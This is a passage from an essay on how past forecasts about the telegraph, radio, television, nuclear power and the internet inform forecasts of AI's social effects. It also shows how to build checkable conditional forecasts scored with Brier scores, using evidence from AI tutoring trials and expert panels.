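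### The same errors about earlier technologies

People made similar inferences long before the internet. In 1858, when the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that it would bind all nations together and that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" (quoted in Elon University's *1830s – 1860s: Telegraph*). The American Civil War began three years later, and both armies used the telegraph. Others expected the telegraph to make newspapers obsolete, but newspapers became some of its best customers. Western Union had about 100,000 miles of wire by 1866, and complaints about its power eventually led Congress to regulate telegraph rates.

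Radio revived the hope of peace. In 1899 the *New York Times* expected it to put all nations "upon terms of intimacy". In 1922 the magazine *Radio Broadcast* said government would become "a living thing to its citizens". This came true in a way. Elon University's *1890s – 1930s: Radio* points out that Roosevelt, Churchill and Hitler all used radio to influence the public. But American stations came to depend on commercial sponsors, who wanted large audiences, so music and comedy took up far more airtime than government or education.

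People then hoped that television would educate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s* includes a 1935 picture of a professor of the future lecturing to students through a screen. American television took over radio's sponsors and so favored entertainment, as radio had. Britain funded radio and television with a license fee, and the BBC broadcast more talks and lessons, though many listeners tuned in to a commercial station in Luxembourg for livelier programs. The difference between the two countries suggests that the revenue model mattered, as it did on the internet.

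Skeptics repeated themselves too. A *New York Times* reviewer wrote in 1939 that "the average American family hasn't time" for television, because people would have to sit and watch it. The number of American households with a set rose from about 8,000 in 1946 to 45.7 million in 1960, according to Elon University's *1920s – 1960s: Television*.

These quotations have the same selection bias as the internet ones, and some may not be genuine. Elon University, for example, gives no source for the remark attributed to Lord Kelvin that radio had no future. Wise's systematic study of forecasts from 1890 to 1940 is better evidence that people misjudged technology's effects long before the internet.

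Forecasts about the telegraph, radio, television and the internet might share errors that don't extend to other technologies, because all four carry messages. Nuclear power is a useful check. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to live much longer and to know of famines only from history. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100.

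Strauss's main error was about cost, which makes it a failed capability forecast. (Some of his defenders think he was talking about fusion, which is still in development.) Electricity never became almost free, so nobody learned what that would do to society. But the history of nuclear power is evidence against technological determinism. The physics was the same in France and the United States, but the French government was determined to build reactors. France came to get about 70 percent of its electricity from them, compared with about a fifth in the United States.

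The earlier cases give less support to the idea that money causes the errors. Briggs and Maverick were carried away by the telegraph, though they were journalists with none to sell. Samuel Morse, who did have one to sell, was careful, writing in 1838 that it would be used "for good or for evil, as it shall be properly or improperly directed." In 1913 prosecutors tried the radio inventor Lee de Forest for fraud, partly because he had told investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years. The jury acquitted him, and a voice crossed in 1915. The errors seem to come more from how people reason about new technology than from their financial stake in it.

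### How AI forecasters' circumstances differ

People who forecast AI's benefits often stand to gain a lot if others believe them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls a prediction "a command disguised as a description" in The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*. If an executive says that AI will do your job next year, and enough companies believe it, they will buy the product and reorganize around it, and so make the forecast come true. This account works well for forecasts of how many people will use AI, but less well for forecasts of its benefits, because a company's belief in a medicine doesn't make it effective.

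AI is also much more expensive to build than a browser. Netscape went public with $17 million of revenue, whereas OpenAI told investors that it expected to lose $44 billion before making a profit in 2029, according to TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025). A company that needs to raise so much money has a strong reason to make big promises. But since only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, governments know whom to regulate, whereas Barlow thought that trying to regulate the internet would be hopeless.

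The sales pitch has also changed. In the *TIME* article, the historian Kate Flach writes that technology companies in the 1990s sold the internet to households with talk of leisure and human progress, while AI companies tell businesses that they will be "left behind" without AI. Businesses may check such claims more carefully than families did. But when a business buys AI to replace workers, it can benefit while those workers lose out, so its satisfaction is weaker evidence that the technology is good for society.

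The public distrusted AI early, and for several years surveys have found more Americans worried than excited about it. This differs only partly from the internet's reception, since Flach recalls that the press of the mid-1990s was preoccupied with online pornography and fraud. Distrust doesn't make a company's forecast more accurate, but it affects the outcome. Worried voters may get rules passed before the harm is done, and they may also refuse to use something that would have helped them.

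Many of AI's makers warn about it too. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have backed calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. Gates, who promised in 1995 that consumers everywhere would benefit from the internet, now expects catastrophic cyberattacks and mass job losses unless governments act. In *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I.* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026), he calls the idea that the AI industry can regulate itself "insane".

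A skeptic can say that such warnings are advertising, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that AI's makers present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why Amodei declines to promise that AI will favor democracy. The warnings make some of the essays less deterministic than *Being Digital*. But they are little help in checking the capability forecasts, because the warnings and the promises usually assume the same very capable AI, and both will be wrong if it doesn't arrive.

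Finally, today's forecasters know what happened to the internet, but this is less reassuring than it seems because forecasters in the 1990s knew what had happened to radio. In a 1995 *Wired* article excerpted by Elon University, Todd Lappin wrote that hopes for radio had ended in commercial broadcasting, and asked what would happen if the Web were "overrun by swarms of inane mass marketeers". He was right to worry, but he had no visible effect on the magazine's other writers. Altman's forecast of intelligence "too cheap to meter" takes its wording from one of the most famous failed forecasts of the twentieth century. He may have chosen the phrase to show that he knew the risk, but he didn't explain why his forecast would turn out better.

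AI can do work, including research, while the internet mostly carried the results of work people had done. This is the only difference between the two that might remove the grounds for caution.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it, as they do of other tools, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades.

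They separate several stages that forecasters tend to treat as one. Someone first invents a method, such as the large language model. Someone else turns it into a product, such as a code editor that writes programs. A few people start using it to make simple apps, and much later, companies, laws and habits change to fit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and progress in the first doesn't remove the limits on the last.

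Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that many of these limits lie outside the AI. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from not replacing it is well known. Better equipment has existed for a long time, so a more capable AI wouldn't by itself solve the problem. For the same reason, they say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view.

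Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a forecast by one of their opponents. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", described what AI would be like each year until 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he mostly got the direction of social change wrong, which he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his mistake about AI is the one Wise's study would lead us to expect.

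A view compatible with any breakthrough is hard to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find theirs almost tautological. They have made some testable predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. They also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Later evidence counts against that claim. METR found in November 2026 that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

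That finding appears in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), which sets out the case that AI has no close precedent. Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do research can speed up its own development, and it might then work on the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. According to METR, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The 2025 expert panel had been divided about the Millennium Prize problems, but AI helped solve two of them in 2026, 14 years before the panel's deadline.

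Skeptical forecasters have done badly on questions about AI's capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Someone who had said 23 percent would also have thought a gold-medal score unlikely, but would have given it ten times the probability. The starting estimates that usually work for these forecasters were apparently too low for AI.

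Williams, a philosopher, doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years. Changes that large almost never happen, so he wants very strong evidence before expecting one. But he thinks the good skeptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, and that people who expect superintelligence are right about its direction. His view is persuasive about capabilities but less clearly right about social effects. The internet optimists were right that the network would reach almost everyone, but wrong about whether political freedom would grow or shrink.

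The evidence of 2026 therefore hasn't settled the dispute. The mathematical results and METR's assessment favor those who say AI is unprecedented, while the ordinary growth of American productivity is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In October, Narayanan still argued in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) that past technologies offer a road map. The title sums up his side's reply fairly well, since being able to design a new air traffic system doesn't mean being allowed to install it. Much depends on how many of the remaining obstacles are work, which AI can do, and how many are other people's decisions.

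The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to develop gradually into something close to artificial general intelligence over the next few decades. If so, "normal" is an odd word for the technology, and the disagreement is largely about whether people will have time to adapt.

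A third group chooses older precedents. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mocks forecasters who expect AI to dissolve human institutions of every kind. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, prefers to compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also compress what millions of people know into something others can act on. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) compares AI to a "lossy JPG", an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Prices and official forms also discard detail, and people have fought for centuries over who sets them and what they leave out. On this view, the internet's history is relevant but too short, and we should expect long conflicts over who controls AI.

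### How much weight the internet deserves

A forecaster can use more than one class. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will behave like electricity and the internet, and a 40 percent chance that it has no close precedent. She can make an estimate under each assumption and average the two, weighted by those probabilities. The estimates in this table are invented to illustrate the method, and the last column shows the result if her weights change to 20 and 80 percent.

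| Question | If AI is like electricity and the internet | If AI has no close precedent | Weights 60/40 | Weights 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI double a rich country's growth rate by 2036? | 5% | 40% | 19% | 33% |
| Will people share the gains evenly without any new policy? | 15% | 10% | 13% | 11% |

The choice of class heavily affects her answer about growth but hardly changes her answer about sharing. A more capable AI might even make sharing harder, because most people get their share of the economy through wages, and an AI that can replace workers would weaken their claim to that share.

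Some lessons also apply even if AI is unlike anything before it, because they concern mistakes in reasoning. The slow spread of electricity is a statistical lesson, so it applies only to technologies that resemble electricity. But inferring equal shares from low prices is a mistake however powerful AI is, and an essay that relies on that inference has a gap. There is a similar gap in inferring good government from good advice, or in promising a frank AI tutor without asking who pays for it. The internet's record is useful here mainly because it shows that clever people overlook such gaps and that the gaps matter.

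Arguments about speed depend on how closely AI resembles the earlier cases, so the forty years that electric motors took to spread may be a poor guide to the next ten years of AI. Even so, the forecasters' record on capabilities shouldn't be assumed to carry over fully to their forecasts of social effects, as Kokotajlo's scenario illustrates. How long hospitals, schools and offices take to change what they do with AI will soon be better evidence on this point than anything from the 1990s.

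## Making a forecast of AI's social effects that can be checked

Andreessen's forecast of an AI tutor for every child has no date and no measure of learning, so nobody can show that it is wrong. A forecaster could let readers check it in 2030 by adding the details that internet forecasters tended to leave out.

| What to write down | The mistake it guards against | Entry for AI tutoring |
|---|---|---|
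| The measure | Vague words that fit any result | A gain of at least 0.1 standard deviations in average mathematics scores at age 15, on a test without AI |
| The date | Deadlines that move | Tests that pupils take by the end of 2030 |
| The population | Treating early users as typical | Every pupil in the country, including those who never open the tutor |
| Who pays | Leaving out the revenue model | Schools, advertisers or hardly anyone |
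| Who could resist or adapt | Technological determinism | Teachers who ignore the tutor, and pupils who use it to get answers |
| What would have happened anyway | Crediting the technology with every change | Scores in similar schools that don't have the tutor yet |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. A country's scores move with its curriculum, its school budgets and events such as the pandemic, so a rise alone would be weak evidence that the tutor worked. If the government gave the tutor to randomly chosen districts first, scores in the districts still waiting would show what would have happened without it. If families instead decide for themselves whether to download an app, there is no such comparison group, so the forecaster should name some judges in advance and accept their estimate.

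### Conditional forecasts and the Brier score

The tutor will probably differ depending on who pays for it, so it makes sense to make a separate conditional forecast for each way of paying and then combine them. The numbers here are illustrative.

| How the country pays for AI tutoring | Probability | Chance of the 0.1 gain in that case | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| School licences | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
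| Advertising-funded apps | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Little adoption | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.225 |

The forecaster gives the gain a 22.5 percent chance. The 0.05 mostly allows for the judges being wrong, since a tutor that few pupils use can hardly raise the national average. Someone who disagrees with the forecast can now say which estimate they dispute. An optimist, for example, might accept all three chances of success but think that schools are more likely to pay.

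The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade such forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here is how the forecast compares with a flat forecast of 0.5, which anyone could make without thinking:

| Forecast | Score if the gain happens | Score if it doesn't |
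|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | (1 − 0.225)² = 0.601 | (0 − 0.225)² = 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The more careful forecaster does better if scores fail to rise and much worse if they do. She can expect to beat the flat forecast as long as the true chance of a rise is below about 0.36. One result can't show which forecaster is better, so comparing them requires scoring many forecasts.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.225 and says so, her expected score is 0.174. If she says 0 to sound decisive, it rises to 0.225, and if she says 0.5 to be safe, it rises to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way "proper". Some of the old forecasting studies that Open Philanthropy examined used rules that weren't proper, so their forecasters could improve their expected scores by misstating their beliefs.

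In 2030 someone should grade the separate parts of the forecast as well as the total. If schools bought licences, the forecaster's 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not scores rose, so she gets no credit for special knowledge of licences. If advertising paid and scores didn't rise, her 0.15 gets a very good Brier score of 0.0225. Whichever case occurs, her forecasts for the other two will remain untested.

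The table doesn't show that buying licences would raise a country's chance of success from 0.15 to 0.5. Countries that buy licences may also have teachers who are better at getting pupils to use them, and buying licences wouldn't give other countries such teachers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes this as the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal one. He notes that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, are testing AI forecasters on a copy of the computer game *Civilization*. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a country's schools.

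### Trials of AI tutors

Forecasters should base the chances of success on trials where possible, and there are now quite a few. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 experiments on AI and learning. It also cites a review of 747 randomized trials in education, in which the median effect was 0.10. Raising a country's average by 0.1 is harder than these figures suggest, because most of the AI experiments were short and they measured only the students who took part. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.19 and does nothing for anyone else, more than half of the country's pupils have to use it for the average to rise by 0.1.

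The trial closest to the forecast was less encouraging. It ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy, a website for practicing mathematics, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them and withheld answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all tried the tutor, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. The researchers estimate that a full year of active use would have produced a gain of about 0.14. At that rate, 71 percent of a country's pupils would have to be active users for the country to reach the target.

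Low use is an old problem in educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cites a rule of thumb that about 5 percent of students use a program as its makers recommend. She also reports a more hopeful case, in which an Arizona school district offered 6,000 pupils a tutor called Goblins that could speak to them through a cartoon of their own teacher. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week with it, and that half scored 0.11 higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the keener pupils might have done better anyway.

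Some other trials found larger effects, but under conditions that would be hard to reproduce across a whole country. In British schools, pupils who revised science with Medly, an AI tutor, scored 0.33 higher than pupils who revised as usual, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). But 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the comparison group. Google and the tutoring company Eedi tested a tutor on 165 British pupils in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils with the AI's help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils with only human tutors. However, a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it, which removes much of the saving that makes AI tutoring attractive.

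How a school uses the tutor seems to matter a good deal. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, estimates a gain of 0.68 when AI supplements ordinary lessons, 0.21 when students use it by itself, and 0.09 when it replaces the teacher. A finance ministry that buys AI tutors to hire fewer teachers would be choosing the least effective of the three uses. The review also estimates a gain of 0.39 after one hour, growing by 0.14 each time the hours double. Extending that trend to 64 hours gives a forecast of 1.23, at least 15 times what the Tennessee pupils gained in a school year.

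In several studies, students who had AI learned less. The Turkish trial of an ordinary chatbot is still the clearest case. Contractor and Reyes calculate that pupils whose version gave only hints scored 0.18 higher on the later exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) looked at records from a large mathematics website. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, and they did relatively worse on that same kind of pasteable problem in supervised tests.

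*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result. At the University of Maryland, 30 instructors with 2,379 students were randomly assigned either to add an AI tutor to their courses or to teach without it. Among classes taking the same course, grades were 0.37 lower with the tutor, and activity on the course website was 0.90 lower. Students may have used the tutor in place of work the course already offered. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual ones could have affected the result, and the study compared grades rather than scores on a common test. Still, the university was paying for the tutor and had no reason to keep students chatting, so paying through licences doesn't by itself make a tutor good.

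In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it. Those who could use an ordinary chatbot scored 0.28 higher on a test right afterward and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance. Students who asked the chatbot to explain things seemed to keep their gains, while the few who had it write for them did not. But students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

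Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 studies for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI last. Nobody seems to have run a trial of a tutor funded by advertising, so the 0.15 in the example is largely a guess. The 0.5 for school licences now looks too high. If the Tennessee trial persuades the forecaster to halve it, her total falls from 0.225 to 0.15. The probability that schools will pay can change separately. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, although researchers call the evidence for them "lacking". A forecaster in England should therefore raise the probability of licences and lower the probability that the tutors work.

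### Whether structure makes forecasts better

All this takes much more work than writing an essay, and most of the evidence on whether it helps comes from Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what it meant to call them experts. He began collecting their forecasts, which covered periods of 1 to 25 years.

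The longest of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published results for 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So specialist knowledge can help with some political questions decades ahead. These questions were favorable ones, though, because borders and the list of nuclear powers change slowly, and anyone can see whether they have changed.

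Tetlock's later work gives better evidence about forecasting methods because it included randomized experiments. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock won with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and thousands of volunteers. Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of about an hour, whose lessons included starting from how often similar events had happened. The training improved Brier scores by roughly 10 percent, and working in teams also helped. But according to Open Philanthropy, most of the questions covered only the next one to six months. The volunteers did not have to forecast how a new technology would affect schools by the end of the decade.

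Other evidence suggests that public forecasting platforms are fairly reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were consistently biased in some of the most important areas.

Good forecasters have done badly at predicting AI's progress. This summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, as Alexander notes, and it helped to solve two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI's progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. The companies may therefore be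 the better guide to AI's capabilities, but Todd's scores don't cover its effects on society.

AI can now do some of the forecasting. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. With AI, structured forecasts should take little work, since a program can estimate a hundred branches as easily as three. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

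### The expert panel on AI

The institute also runs the largest attempt to collect structured forecasts about AI's effects. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, every month or so since mid-2025. The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked whether AI would make people better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. These are the shares, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

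| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the United States will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Asking about relationships was worthwhile, since the Elon canvassers' question about intelligence had left them out. But nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score from these figures in 2046, because, like the 81 percent who expected the internet to make us smarter, they are shares of experts rather than probabilities, and because they come with no measure of what counts as a meaningful relationship.

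The same survey included a capability question that was much easier to check. Panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new model.

The institute has begun to ask more precise questions about society. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the institute's ninth survey, which asked about financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that one of the ten largest economies will become less democratic. For questions that no statistic can settle, the survey asked what the panel itself will conclude later. For example, experts give an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

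This method needs careful wording. In an early survey, the institute asked what share of panelists would eventually judge AI's progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, but it first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone who is sure that 30 percent of the panel will say "rapid" and 70 percent "moderate" thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer. A critic explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

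Few of the panel's questions are conditional, though conditional questions would be the most useful to a government. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance is of little use to officials unless they also know whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different investments or policies, as the tutoring example does for different ways of paying.

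### What a checkable forecast can't do

Feedback on forecasts of social effects comes slowly. By the time anyone can score a forecast about 2030, schools will be using tutors quite unlike the one in Tennessee. A forecaster can partly address this by also forecasting the steps in between. If she expects licences to work, she should also give the probability that by the end of 2027 the median pupil with a licence will write to the tutor on most practice days. If that doesn't happen, she can lower her 2030 estimate three years before the deadline.

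A measure can also miss what people care about. Mathematics scores might rise by 0.1 while children become less willing to struggle with a problem alone, or spend less time with their teachers. The measure becomes less reliable if someone has a reason to improve it. A company that must raise test scores to keep its contract can drill pupils in the questions that usually come up, and the forecast will then come true even though the pupils have learned little more mathematics. Forecasting a second measure that the company isn't trying to improve, such as how many pupils choose to go on studying mathematics, helps with this problem.

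Forecasts can also change what people do. In the late 1990s, many engineers warned that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The warnings may have prevented the failures they predicted, though countries that spent much less also had few problems, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Hopeful forecasts can instead help bring about what they predict.

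Suppose the tutoring forecast persuades ministers that advertising-funded apps are unlikely to work well, and the probability of school licences rises from 0.3 to 0.6, with the other two cases falling to 0.25 and 0.15. If the chances of success in each case stay the same, the total probability of success rises from 0.225 to 0.345. The published total is then wrong because ministers acted on the forecast. The conditional forecasts are less affected, since publicity has changed who pays for the tutors but not how well each kind works, which is another reason to publish the whole table.

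Finally, some writers aim more to inspire people than to predict. Amodei has said that he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly because people need a hopeful future to work toward, and a list of probabilities would be a poor way to give them one. Planners also use scenarios for purposes other than prediction. Sarma and colleagues note that defense officials prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. A Brier score is unsuitable for such writing, but its writers can't then count it as a successful prediction if things go well, because that would be retrofitting.

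An author can avoid the problem by adding a few real forecasts to the scenario. Amodei calls 20 percent annual growth in the developing world a dream. He could add the probability that at least one developing country with more than 10 million people will average 15 percent annual growth for five years before 2040, and say how much lower that probability would be if rich countries kept the best AI systems to themselves.
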